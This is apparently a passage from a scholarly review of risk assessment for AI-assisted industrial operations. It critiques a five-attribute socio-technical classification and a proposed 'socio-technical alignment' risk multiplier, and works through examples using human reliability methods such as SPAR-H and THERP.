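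The programmers had no skill to lose, so the experiment shows that assistance can prevent learning. The Polish study suggests, more tentatively, that assistance can also weaken skills people already have. Preventing learning may matter more to a company in the long run, because experienced operators retire and their successors may never have run a transfer without a forecaster. Adaptation would then have left the company without the people it needs for recovery, even though no individual's skills had declined.

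### Who controls updates, and who watches the operators

Regulators pay most attention to changes in the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, normally has to review any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers of AI software, who want to retrain it as data accumulate. A law passed in December 2022 lets manufacturers ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

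A plan has three parts. It describes the intended modifications, including whether they will happen automatically and whether they will be the same at every hospital. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against fixed criteria and telling users about the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The device must stay within its intended use, and a change outside the plan may need a new application. Similarly, for high-risk systems that continue to learn, the European Union's AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance.

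These plans make the model's adaptation deliberate and recorded. In Rasmussen's terms, they draw a boundary and make it visible to the manufacturer. But a model can improve on every test in its plan and still make a hospital less safe, because its users have adapted to the old version. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed this problem in 2019 in experiments where people learned when to trust an AI adviser. An update that made the adviser more accurate could make the team perform worse if it introduced errors where people had learned to rely on it.

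Suppose an old forecasting model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and its replacement gets 930. The replacement might correct 70 of the old errors but make 40 new ones. Operators had learned to be careful with the kinds of cases the old model got wrong, but they have not learned to be careful with the 40 new ones. Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring the share of previously correct answers that stay correct, which here is 860 out of 900, or 96 per cent. A manufacturer could report that figure alongside accuracy with every update.

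A more basic gap is that operators can change while the model stays the same. A change control plan covers only the manufacturer's modifications to the device, so it does not apply if doctors gradually stop looking for growths that the software has not marked. Staffing and doctors' habits are also mostly outside the FDA's remit, because it regulates devices rather than medical practice. In September 2025, however, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how users' behaviour affects performance over time. The EU's AI Act calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to remain aware of automation bias, but a hospital cannot learn from that awareness whether its doctors can still find an adenoma unaided. To find out, the hospital would have to schedule some examinations without the AI, both before and after introducing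 it, and keep comparing the detection rates.

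## Whether the five attributes are a sound test for AI-assisted operations

A hospital that compares detection rates with and without AI is checking its doctors, software and working habits together, because a test of the software alone would miss a decline in the doctors. Flehmig and colleagues offer a general justification for such checks, which is that AI-assisted operations are socio-technical systems. Their argument runs like this:

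1. Socio-technical systems have five attributes: interdependence, complexity, emergence, non-linearity and adaptability.
2. AI-assisted operations have all five.
3. So AI-assisted operations are socio-technical systems.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Cats and most tables have four legs, but that doesn't make those tables cats. The conclusion would follow only if socio-technical systems were the only things with all five attributes.

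The second premise also has weak support. Flehmig and colleagues give one illustrative example per attribute, such as the sensor glitch that combines with an operator's doubt. They draw on Dobbe, on a textbook about AI safety by Dan Hendrycks and on their own analysis, but none of the five examples comes from the records of a real operation. The examples show that an AI-assisted operation could have these attributes, which is much weaker than showing that such operations generally do. In their discussion they call the classification "an interpretative step" and accept that others may see it differently. In their conclusion they claim to have "established" the point, but their evidence supports only the more cautious wording of the discussion.

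### Lakes, markets and control rooms

Many systems that are not socio-technical have all five attributes. In a shallow lake, water plants hold the mud in place, which keeps the water clear, and clear water lets in the light the plants need. If streams wash in more and more phosphorus, little may change for years. Then algae take over, the plants die and the water turns murky. The plants, mud and algae depend on one another and form feedback loops. The clear water arises from their interaction, the last bit of phosphorus has a disproportionately large effect, and the mix of species adjusts as conditions change.

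Researchers who study "complex adaptive systems" intend their definitions to be this general. Holman, Walker and colleagues (2020) collect several of these definitions in *The Binary-Based Model (BBM) for Improved Human Factors Method Selection*. The defining features include large numbers of interacting parts, a large flow of energy, information or material, and a tendency to turn events to advantage, but none of the definitions requires a system to include people or machines.

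The lake fails the first test because Flehmig and colleagues define interdependence as interaction between *social and technical* parts. Without the words "social and technical", it would pass. But including them makes the test circular. An analyst would have to find people and technology in the system before checking for interdependence, and would then already know most of what the test was supposed to reveal.

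A village fish market is a closer case because it contains people. Prices depend on what every buyer and seller does, a rumour of a bad catch can double them in a morning, and the traders adapt every day. But buyers want low prices, sellers want high ones, and nobody runs the market towards a shared aim. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, also expect the elements of a system to serve a shared goal, which the fish market lacks. They hold that a sociotechnical system cannot operate without its human or social elements, and the lake has no people.

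The hydrogen control room has both, as well as technology and an organisation, so it qualifies without any mention of emergence or non-linearity. Flehmig and colleagues use the same reasoning, writing that their classification stems from the way these operations combine operators, technical components and organisational processes. To classify the hydrogen system, they only list its operators, its AI system and sensors, and its procedures and operating company. Their conclusion is therefore right, though not because of the five attributes.

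### What the attributes add

An analyst who has identified people, technology and an organisation still doesn't know how much trouble their interactions could cause. A baker might use an AI forecast to decide how many loaves to bake. The bakery is a small socio-technical system, but if the forecast is ten loaves too high, the baker throws away ten loaves. The baker could learn nearly everything they need to know by testing the forecast on its own. At the hydrogen terminal, testing the forecaster on its own would miss the operator's fading attention, the queue of alerts and the supervisor who punishes false alarms.

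So the attributes are better suited to judging how badly an analyst would go wrong by studying the parts one at a time. That is a matter of degree, but in the three-part argument a system either has each attribute or lacks it, which would put the bakery and the terminal in the same category.

Holman and colleagues show what a graded version could look like. They wanted to help practitioners in human factors, the study of people and the equipment they use, choose among more than 200 methods of analysis. An assessor rates a system from 0 to 1 on twelve conditions, including emergence and non-linear interactions, and averages the ratings in three groups. Their worked example is emptying a two-million-litre cooling pond at a nuclear site. The job scored 0.9 for dependencies between parts, because safety relied on correct dose calculations, shielding and communication together. It scored only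 0.2 for unruly technology, because the equipment was familiar.

| Group | What it covers | Score for the pond |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamism | How far the system changes over time | 0.68 |
| Uncertainty | How little people know about its parts and their connections | 0.38 |
| Multiplicity | How many levels, causes and interactions it has | 0.80 |

They then rated 66 predictive methods in the same way. About 77 per cent of the methods suited only problems of low complexity, so a high score is a sign that a familiar method may not be good enough. The scores are uncertain, since a single specialist supplied the ones for the pond. Holman and colleagues recommend that a mixed team do the rating and write down its reasons.

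### Overlap among the five

The five attributes overlap, so they don't provide five separate pieces of information. Complexity (interconnected parts) and emergence (interactions between parts) both require interdependence in its general sense. Non-linearity overlaps with them less. Part of its definition concerns causes that act together, but a single relay that trips at a set current is non-linear on its own. A single part, such as an operator who learns from experience, can also be adaptable.

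This matters as soon as anyone adds up scores. Suppose an assessor rates two control rooms:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Complexity | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Emergence | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Non-linearity | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Adaptability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of all five | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Average if the first three count as one | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The rooms tie only because the assessor has counted much the same thing three times in each. Counting it once puts Room B well ahead. (Neither average says whether a room is safe, because adaptability can prevent accidents as well as cause them.)

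The overlap does little harm in a checklist. An assessor can map the connections to check for complexity and test the whole system in operation to check for emergence, and a control room needs both. But the original argument relies on five matches between AI-assisted operations and socio-technical systems as independent evidence, which is a problem because three of them are nearly the same.

### What Vicente's list includes

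Kim Vicente, an engineer, drew up a list of eleven characteristics of complex socio-technical systems. It belongs to cognitive work analysis, a method for studying how a workplace shapes what people do in it. Jiancaro, Bayoumi and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing initial implementation of an online community-based exercise intervention*, explain each one briefly. Applied to the hydrogen terminal, they compare with the five attributes roughly as follows:

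| Vicente's characteristic | At the hydrogen terminal | Nearest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Large problem space | Weather, pressure, pipes and ship all matter | Complexity |
| Social | Operators, ship's crew and technicians cooperate | Interdependence |
| Heterogeneous perspectives | The crew wants to sail and the safety manager wants to wait | None |
| Distributed | The model's supplier is in another city | None |
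| Dynamic | A leak takes time to reach a sensor | Adaptability, in part |
| Potentially high hazards | Hydrogen can explode | None |
| Many coupled subsystems | Closing one valve changes the pressure elsewhere | Interdependence and complexity |
| Automated | The emergency shutdown acts by itself | None |
| Uncertain data | Sensors drift or fail | None |
| Mediated interactions | Nobody can see or smell the gas | None |
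| Subject to disturbances | A ship arrives with an unfamiliar coupling | Adaptability, in part |

Six of the eleven items on Vicente's list have no counterpart among the five attributes, and emergence and non-linearity aren't named on the list. Vicente's list mostly covers what makes work hard for the people who do it, while the five attributes cover how the system as a whole behaves.

For AI-assisted operations, uncertain data and mediated interactions seem the most serious omissions from the five attributes. Staff at Three Mile Island relied on a misleading light, and the software on the 737 MAX used data from a miscalibrated sensor. An AI forecast adds another layer between the operator and the gas. An assessor using only the five attributes could describe a control room at length without asking whether its readings are true.

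Vicente's list is no better as a test of whether a system is socio-technical, because a system need not have all eleven characteristics to count, and Jiancaro and colleagues give no minimum number. They used the list to describe an online exercise programme in Toronto for adults living with HIV, in which 33 participants had video sessions with personal trainers and wore activity monitors. They call their description subjective and pragmatic. The list helped them identify the programme's components, and they did not need to prove first that the programme was socio-technical. They went on to record 55 factors that affected its launch, including the weather and participants' motivation.

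The five attributes also omit the influence of the past, although an AI model consists largely of what its developers extracted from old data. *Why do work systems fail*, Read's set of slides for safety practitioners, includes the influence of the environment and the past in a list of only five features of work systems. The definition of adaptability covers the environment, at least as something the system adjusts to, but not the past.

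### The fifteen tenets and their validation

The most thoroughly examined list comes from *Back to the future*, in which Grant, Salmon and colleagues asked whether theories about what causes accidents could help predict them. They reviewed the most frequently cited systems models, by Rasmussen, Hollnagel, Perrow, Leveson and Dekker, and found 27 recurring ideas. A workshop of specialists then evaluated and combined them, and the published set has fifteen "systems thinking tenets".

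Six of the fifteen resemble one of the five attributes: emergence, non-linear interactions, feedback loops, coupling, functional dependencies and performance variability. The other nine have no close match:

- Vertical integration: decisions at higher levels influence behaviour below, and information about that behaviour travels back up.
- Constraints: something limits or influences what each part can do.
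- Normal performance: people do the work in a certain way, whatever the written procedure requires.
- Modularity: subsystems interact although people design and run them independently.
- Linear interactions: some causes have direct and predictable effects.
- Decrementalism, sensitive dependence on initial conditions, unruly technologies and the contribution of the protective structure: these are four of Dekker's five features of drift.

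Flehmig and colleagues most need to add vertical integration. They include the organisation in their definition of a socio-technical system, but none of their five attributes concerns the difference between managers and operators. At Bhopal, a decision to cut costs disabled several safeguards at once. At Überlingen, managers had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years. Both accidents involved interdependence and complexity, but looking for those attributes would not lead an investigator to examine management's role.

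The workshop also concluded that each tenet needs a safe and an unsafe form, because the same property can prevent accidents or cause them. Feedback, for example, protects a plant when it reaches the right person but not when it stops at a frightened supervisor. The five attributes are ambiguous in the same way, which is another reason that finding all five in a control room does not show whether the room is safe.

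The fifteen are less useful than the five for classifying systems, though, because a list that contains both linear and non-linear interactions will fit almost any system. The definitions of coupling and functional dependencies are also hard to tell apart, since both describe relationships between components.

Researchers have tested the tenets in two ways. In one, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity theory in accident causation*, looked for them in eleven catastrophes, using Rasmussen's AcciMap charts of decisions and events. They concluded that the tenets can be said to play a role in causing accidents, but they came to doubt whether AcciMap can find them. One possible reason is that a chart of events has no obvious place for a property like modularity.

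In *Towards a unified model of accident causation*, Salmon, Hulme and colleagues (2022) instead ran a Delphi study with experts, in which participants comment on proposals over several rounds until they largely agree. After three rounds, the fifteen tenets had become fourteen, and the experts considered ten of them important for a single model of how accidents happen.

Neither study shows that the tenets predict accidents. The eleven cases were all catastrophes, so they cannot show how often the same conditions exist in workplaces where nothing goes wrong. The Delphi participants were specialists in accident causation and systems thinking. Their agreement is good evidence that the definitions are clear, but much weaker evidence that the theory is true. Paul Salmon was an author of all three papers. Grant and colleagues recommended testing how far the tenets can predict accidents. Still, researchers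 have scrutinized the tenets more than the five attributes, which Flehmig and colleagues took from one textbook.

### What AI changes in a socio-technical system

All these lists predate the widespread use of AI at work or take little account of it. Researchers disagree about whether AI is just another technical part of the system or something that doesn't fit the older theory.

Kudina and van de Poel start from the three usual parts of a socio-technical system: technologies, human agents and institutions. By "institutions" they mean social rules, whether laws or habits, and not organisations. They then describe van de Poel's 2020 proposal to add two more parts for AI. One is the artificial agent, which acts on its own and adapts to its environment without having intentions. The other is the technical norm, which governs artificial agents much as social rules govern people.

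The second addition is needed because software cannot pick up a social rule. Suppose everyone at the terminal knows not to start a transfer while passengers are boarding the ferry at the next berth. People follow the rule because others expect it of them, and a new operator learns it within a week. An artificial agent controlling the pumps would follow it only if somebody had put it into code or training data, and unwritten rules are the easiest to forget.

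By this definition, however, the hydrogen forecaster is not an artificial agent, because it stays the same between updates. The control room therefore consists of the three traditional parts. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that AI systems are harder to control than traditional socio-technical systems, and more prone to unintended consequences, because they learn and evolve. This argument is also plausible for a model that retrains itself in use, but it gives little reason to worry about one that stays the same for a year.

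Dobbe defines an AI system as technical artefacts, people and institutions together. He adds no new parts to the socio-technical system, but emphasises the institutions. In his example, a police force uses a model to predict crime, and engineers adjust the model to remove bias from its output. Officers can still use their discretion in ways that produce more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. Those arrests become data for the next version of the model, so the bias returns even though the engineers corrected the earlier one.

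Kudina and van de Poel make a similar point about software that looks for welfare fraud. Its fairness depends partly on whether officials may depart from its advice and whether citizens can appeal. In a control room, two operators using the same forecaster will respond differently to a warning if only one needs a manager's permission to stop a transfer. Drawing attention to such rules is the institutional view's most useful contribution, because a company can change them quickly.

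Xu and Gao think sociotechnical theory needs an update, which they call "intelligent sociotechnical systems". They compare older technology with AI on sixteen points. With older technology, they write, only humans make decisions, output is as designed, and systems are relatively closed and static. With AI, people and machines share decisions, output can be biased or unpredictable, and system boundaries become fuzzy. They therefore propose nine revised design principles, most of which give people the leading role or final authority. They want designers to apply these at four levels, from a single person with an AI system up to society.

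The contrast exaggerates how new this is. MCAS and the relays in the 2003 blackout acted without any human decision. Open-systems theorists rejected the idea of workplaces as closed systems decades ago, and the Tavistock researchers saw coal crews reorganise themselves in the 1950s. Xu and Gao also say that their principles still need validation. They make a stronger case for looking beyond the single organisation, arguing that designing each human-AI system well cannot guarantee the safety of the larger network. The two airlines' conflicting manuals at Überlingen illustrate why.

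Herrmann compares socio-technical design principles with guidelines for human-centred AI drawn from 18 papers, and finds gaps in both. The AI guidelines tend to propose technical solutions. For example, if an operator cannot understand a forecast, the guidelines recommend a more explainable model, whereas a socio-technical designer might also give the operator a data analyst to call. The socio-technical principles mostly protect people who work inside the system and neglect fairness to those outside it.

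The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how serious that second gap can be. According to Dobbe, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and the country's data protection agency concluded that the authorities had used a risk classification system. The families were not operators, managers or suppliers, so an analyst who drew the boundary around the benefits office could have found all five attributes inside it and missed the people who were harmed.

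### When the AI acts and a person reviews

Flehmig and colleagues limit their claim to AI that supports the decisions of human operators, but the class of socio-technical systems is wider. Dobbe includes AI that automates decisions. Saleh and Paprzycki (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, include agentic AI, which perceives, plans and acts with considerable independence. They argue that algorithms, data, organisational practices, regulation and social norms together produce its behaviour. This seems right, since somebody still chooses the agent's task, gives it access to equipment and answers for the result.

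The lessons about operators transfer less well than the classification. In the hydrogen control room, the valve stays as it is until the operator acts, so the AI's good advice goes unused if the operator is inattentive. If an AI system controlled the valve, it would move unless the operator objected in time, and inattention would let bad decisions through.

Speed makes review harder still. Suppose an AI system makes 600 decisions an hour and 2 per cent of them, or 12, are wrong. A person who examines 30 decisions an hour, picked at random, would see an error about every 100 minutes. Even if they recognised every error they saw, they would miss 95 per cent of the total.

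A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what can happen when a person only monitors an automated system. A self-driving Uber test vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. The test driver was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she had been looking at her phone. Dobbe reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board identified the driver's role as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and the lack of an adequate way to counter their complacency.

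Dobbe also cites critics who warn that human oversight can become "rubber stamping". A company could point to a human reviewer as proof that its system is safe, then blame the reviewer for failures they had little control over. In the calculation above, those failures would include the 95 per cent of errors that the reviewer could not have been expected to see.

Herrmann warns that using a stop button to halt an automated process can be dangerous if some of the people involved don't know that it has stopped. At the terminal, a ship's crew might disconnect a hose thinking that the AI system was still controlling the pressure. He prefers temporary, easily reversed interventions that affect only part of the process. Dobbe repeats three similar principles from Leveson: operators should have more than one way to reach a safe state, they should be able to act in small steps with enough time and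 feedback, and reversible errors should be visible before they do serious harm.

The experiments on AI advice are a poor guide to such operations, because their participants received a suggestion and then made the decision themselves. Accidents with older automation are a better guide. In the 737 MAX accidents, the MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down without any input from the pilots, who had to work out why while they struggled to bring it back up.

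## Bringing the attributes into risk assessment

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds if MCAS moved the aircraft's nose by mistake. Every risk assessment contains assumptions like this. Engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely it is, and decide whether they can accept the danger. Careful arithmetic won't correct an estimate that ignores how people and machines affect each other. Flehmig and colleagues think the usual risk equation encourages this omission, and propose adding a term to it.

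### Two equations for risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst writes down a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, then does the same for every other scenario. The risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

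People often shorten this to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick consider misleading. A one-in-ten chance of injuring one person and a one-in-10,000 chance of injuring 1,000 people both average 0.1 injuries, but a port would prepare for them very differently. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that shows the probability of exceeding each level of damage. Because those probabilities are themselves uncertain, they think a full account needs a family of curves.

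No list of scenarios is complete. Critics had raised this objection to a well-known study of reactor safety, and Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category for everything nobody has thought of. The analyst estimates its probability from whatever evidence there is, including the fact that no such accident has happened yet. Accidents from unforeseen interactions belong in this category, but a clean record puts only a loose limit on their probability. If a terminal has made 2,000 transfers without an unlisted accident, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) gives an upper limit of 0.15 per cent per transfer, with 95 per cent confidence. Suppose one transfer in 100 has a leak and one leak in 1,000 leads to a listed accident. The listed risk is then 0.001 per cent per transfer, so the unlisted risk could be 150 times larger and still be consistent with the terminal's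 record.

Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, starts from probability times severity and adds two factors:

Risk = sum over all hazardous events of (probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability)

Hendrycks explains the terms of the equation with the example of a slippery floor. Exposure is how many people cross it and for how long, and probability is how likely each of them is to slip. Severity depends on whether the floor is carpet or marble, and vulnerability depends on the age and bone strength of the person who falls. At the hydrogen terminal, keeping passengers away from the berth would reduce exposure. Hendrycks says the equation is meant to show which changes raise or lower risk and is not mathematically rigorous.

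His extra factors make some assumptions easier to see, but they don't require a new definition of risk, because an analyst can include them in the triplets by listing "leak with passengers nearby" and "leak with the berth empty" as separate scenarios. Whether a new definition is needed is also a question for the term that Flehmig and colleagues propose.

### The alignment variable

Flehmig and colleagues reviewed risk standards, textbooks and recent proposals for AI, and found no equation with an explicit term for the way people, technology and organisation work together. They call their new term socio-technical alignment, or STA, and write

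R = STA × {(s₁, f₁, c₁), (s₂, f₂, c₂), …}

where *f* is a scenario's likelihood and *c* its consequences. STA can take any value above 0, up to and including 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged. A value below 1 means that the AI system, the operators and the organisation fit together well enough to reduce the risk, and a value above 1 means that a poor fit increases it.

STA has three parts:

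- The technical part covers transparency, such as whether the AI system or its developers communicate what it does, how it works, where it is meant to operate and what its limits are.
- The human part covers the operators' competence, relevant knowledge and trust in the system.
- The organisational part covers matters such as safety culture and the quality of training.

Flehmig and colleagues write that STA is a function of these three parts but do not specify the function, except that STA can be below 1 only if all three parts are aligned. This rule excludes averaging or multiplying the scores. If the technical and human parts each score 0.6 and the organisational part scores 1.5, the average is 0.9 and the product is 0.54, so either method would lower the estimated risk for a badly run company. Taking the worst of the three scores gives 1.5 and satisfies the rule, but the company could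 then retrain all its operators and see no change in STA until it also improved its safety culture.

Scoring the parts is also hard. Trust, for example, can be too low or too high. Operators who distrust a reliable forecaster ignore its warnings, while operators who trust it completely stop checking the sensors. An assessor would have to measure both the operators' trust and the system's actual reliability, then score how well they match.

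### The hydrogen terminal in numbers

Flehmig and colleagues test the idea on two designs of the hydrogen terminal. The second design adds a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data. Both designs share an event tree, a diagram that starts with a release of hydrogen and branches at each later event. The AI system either predicts that the gas will pass the limit or fails to. If it gives a warning, the operator either acts in time or doesn't. If the AI system or the operator fails, the outcome depends on the automatic shutdown.

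They argue that an assessor using the traditional equation would typically expect the two additions to reduce risk, because the AI system would miss fewer releases. Their warning that extra monitoring can increase risk comes from this case. They point out that the additions burden operators and also require the company to introduce new procedures and training for cases where the monitor, the AI system and an experienced operator disagree.

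The case has no numbers and, as the paper states, does not formally validate STA. The paper also cites a lack of data, the expertise needed to assess the three parts, and the unsettled question of how to weight them. Its most important concession is that the traditional equation can already contain socio-technical attributes as "latent variables". These attributes can affect the likelihoods without having their own symbol, though an assessor may then neglect them.

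Invented figures show how much follows from this concession. Let *m* be the share of releases that the AI system misses, *h* the share of alerts on which the operator fails, and *d* the share of occasions on which the shutdown fails. Then

accident probability per release = [m + (1 − m) × h] × d

If the AI system misses 5 per cent, the operator fails on 10 per cent of alerts and the shutdown fails 1 per cent of the time, the result is [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10] × 0.01 = 0.00145. (This counts every failed shutdown as an accident, although some gas clouds would never meet a spark. It also assumes that the operator never notices a release the AI system has missed.) Suppose the safeguards cut the misses to 2 per cent:

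| Outcomes per 100,000 releases | Original design | Safeguards, operators fail on 10% | Safeguards, operators fail on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer continues safely | 85,500 | 88,200 | 83,300 |
| Shutdown works | 14,355 | 11,682 | 16,533 |
| Accident | 145 | 118 | 167 |

If the operators fail as often as before, the safeguards prevent 27 accidents. If the safeguards confuse the operators, so that they fail on 15 per cent of alerts, there are 22 more accidents than before. The benefit disappears when the operators' failure rate, *h*, satisfies 0.02 + 0.98*h* = 0.145, which gives an *h* of about 12.8 per cent. An increase of less than three percentage points in the operators' failure rate therefore cancels the benefit of a 60 per cent cut in the AI system's misses.

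So Flehmig and colleagues are right that adding safeguards can increase risk, but this calculation used only the ordinary equation. In this example, the mistake they fear is copying the operators' 10 per cent figure from the old design into the assessment of the new one.

### Problems with a single multiplier

An assessor could get the same total by leaving the operators at 10 per cent and setting STA to 1.42, since 118 × 1.42 is about 167, but the accidents would be divided wrongly between scenarios. In the safeguarded design, 20 of the 118 accidents follow a release that the AI system missed. Confusing the operators does not affect these, yet the multiplier raises them to 28. The other 98 follow an alert and should rise to 147, but the multiplier raises them only to 139. A manager needs the correct breakdown to decide whether to spend money on the model or on training.

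The equation gives worse results for outcomes without an accident. Confused operators complete fewer transfers, but multiplying every likelihood by 1.42 raises the number of safe transfers from 88,200 to about 125,000, which is more than the total of 100,000 releases. Flehmig and colleagues write that their multiplication sign "indicates interaction", so they may not intend it to be used for arithmetic. In that case, the equation records that alignment matters but gives the analyst no way to calculate its effect.

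A single multiplier for all accidents is correct only for a barrier that every accident has to get past. The shutdown is such a barrier, but its failure rate *d* can be used this way only if it is the same on every branch. If the shutdown reads the same sensor as the AI system, as it may, a failed sensor disables both. Suppose the shutdown fails on 20 per cent of the releases that the AI system misses and on 1 per cent of the others. The original design then has an accident probability of 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.095 × 0.01 = 0.01095. The safeguarded design with confused operators has a probability of 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.147 × 0.01 = 0.00547, about half as much, so the safeguards are now worth having even if they confuse people. Whether the company should install them depends on the link between the shutdown and the AI system, which an overall alignment score would hide.

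Double counting is another danger. If the company measures its operators' 15 per cent failure rate in a simulator, the figure already reflects their poor training. An assessor who then applies an STA of 1.4 because training is poor counts the training twice and raises the accident probability from 0.00167 to 0.00234. To avoid this, every likelihood would have to describe an imaginary terminal with an STA of exactly 1, but accident records and simulator tests come from real terminals.

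The range is also arbitrary. STA can at most double the risk, but if operators failed on half of all alerts, the safeguarded terminal would have more than four times as many accidents (510 per 100,000 releases instead of 118). There is no matching limit on reducing the risk, so an assessor could divide it by 100 for a good safety culture.

STA might still be useful as a prompt. An assessor who has to fill in a box for alignment will at least ask whether the operators understand the monitor. The assessor should then adjust the likelihoods of the scenarios the answer affects.

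### Human reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers have been changing those likelihoods for decades. In human reliability analysis, an analyst estimates how often people will fail at a task and adjusts the estimate for their circumstances. SPAR-H, a simple method that the US nuclear regulator uses, starts with an error rate of 1 per cent for diagnosing a problem and 0.1 per cent for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies the rate by up to eight factors. *Human Error Quantification Using Performance Shaping Factors in the SPAR-H Method* (Blackman, Gertman and Boring, 2008) lists these factors and their values. Those for diagnosis are below, each next to the part of STA it most resembles.

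| Factor | Highest multiplier | Lowest multiplier | Nearest part of STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10, or certain failure | 0.01 | None |
| Stress | 5 | 1 | None |
| Complexity of the task | 5 | 0.1 | Human |
| Experience and training | 10 | 0.1 | Human and organisational |
| Procedures | 50 | 0.5 | Organisational |
| Displays and controls | 50 | 0.5 | Technical |
| Fitness for duty | 5, or certain failure | 1 | Human, in part |
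| Work processes, including safety culture | 2 | 0.8 | Organisational |

If an operator has barely enough time to diagnose a leak, SPAR-H multiplies the 1 per cent failure rate by 10, which happens to give the 10 per cent used for the hydrogen terminal. A monitor that makes the task moderately complex doubles the rate to 20 per cent, well above the break-even point. The safeguarded design then has 216 accidents per 100,000 releases. If the operators are highly trained, a multiplier of 0.1 reduces their failure rate to 2 per cent and the number of accidents to 40. In this calculation, the human and organisational influences affect only the operator's branch of the tree.

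Flehmig and colleagues do not discuss these methods, so the gap they identify is narrower than it seems. In *Technical Report on Risk Assessment of Safety-critical Socio-technical Systems*, Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina describe a similar approach in the automotive standard ISO 26262, which rates a hazard by its severity, by exposure to it, and by how well the operator can control the situation. But a rating for control covers much less than a description of the whole organisation would. Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina also cite an earlier review which found that most risk assessment methods for socio-technical systems looked only at human error and did not treat safety as a property of the system.

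SPAR-H grew out of an older and more detailed method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), whose handbook dates from 1983. THERP also deals with dependence, which means that one failure makes the next more likely. Suppose a terminal adds a second operator to catch the first one's mistakes. If the second would fail on a share *k* of alerts when working independently, the chance of failing after the first has failed is

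a + (1 − a) × k

where *a* is the degree of dependence. THERP has five levels of it. For two operators who each fail on 10 per cent of alerts, they give:

| Dependence | Value of *a* | Second fails after the first has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

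The second operator may therefore prevent nine-tenths of the failures or none, depending on whether the two share a screen, a briefing and a habit of trusting the forecast. THERP describes pairs of human actions, but its formula also fits an AI system and an operator who miss the same hazards. (In the earlier illustration of shared misses, where the operator's miss rate rose from 10 to 60 per cent, dependence was slightly above THERP's "high" level.)

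THERP's values for *a* deserve less confidence than their precision suggests. They never had a documented basis, and the THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available. According to *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026), analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park estimated *a* from the errors of students who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, which would make THERP's low and moderate levels too optimistic.

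Yang and Park acknowledge that this result is preliminary. Each estimate depends on only one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students. Yang and Park also had to assume a value for *k*, and they used SPAR-H's 0.1 per cent for actions, although between 6 and 33 per cent of the students failed at the first action in each pair. If *k* were 10 per cent, the lowest estimate of *a* would fall from 20 per cent to 11. Their regression also found less dependence between actions that used different parts of the display, and a control room could try separating actions this way at little expense.

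SPAR-H has a similar weakness. The method's main documents did not make clear where its multipliers came from, and Boring and Blackman (2007) traced them to THERP in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Some combinations of multipliers also give impossible results. Those for a misleading display (50) and barely enough time (10) together turn a 1 per cent error rate into 500 per cent, so analysts have to cap or correct the product. Blackman and colleagues themselves write that the method does not guarantee valid estimates.

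The factors also overlap, since good training reduces stress and makes a task seem simpler. Groth (2009) found such overlap in almost every set of factors that human reliability analysts use, but few methods allowed for it. An analyst who penalises one weakness under three factors counts it three times, which is the same mistake as adding STA to simulator data.

None of the eight factors is specific to AI. An assessor could record misplaced trust under fitness for duty, which includes overconfidence, or under displays, where the worst rating covers instruments so unreliable that operators ignore them. But the base rates come from nuclear control rooms of the 1980s, and nobody knows whether they apply to a person who has supervised an accurate forecaster for two years. In SPAR-H, poor management can also do no more than double the operator's error rate. Adjusting that rate cannot represent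 the management decisions at Bhopal, which put several safety devices out of action at the same time.

### STPA

Event trees and error rates are useful only after someone has thought of the scenario. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure for finding scenarios, based on Leveson's STAMP model of safety as a control problem. It has four steps:

1. The analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries or a damaged ship, and on the hazards that could lead to them, such as hydrogen collecting in the air.
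2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, with which commands, and what feedback comes back. At the terminal, it would include the AI system, its monitor, the operators, their manager and the regulator.
3. They take each command in turn and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command, or cause people or equipment not to carry out a safe one, and write requirements to prevent it.

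In the third step, the analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Suppose the terminal's new monitor can withhold a forecast that it classifies as unreliable:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A sensor has failed, but the forecast still reaches the operator |
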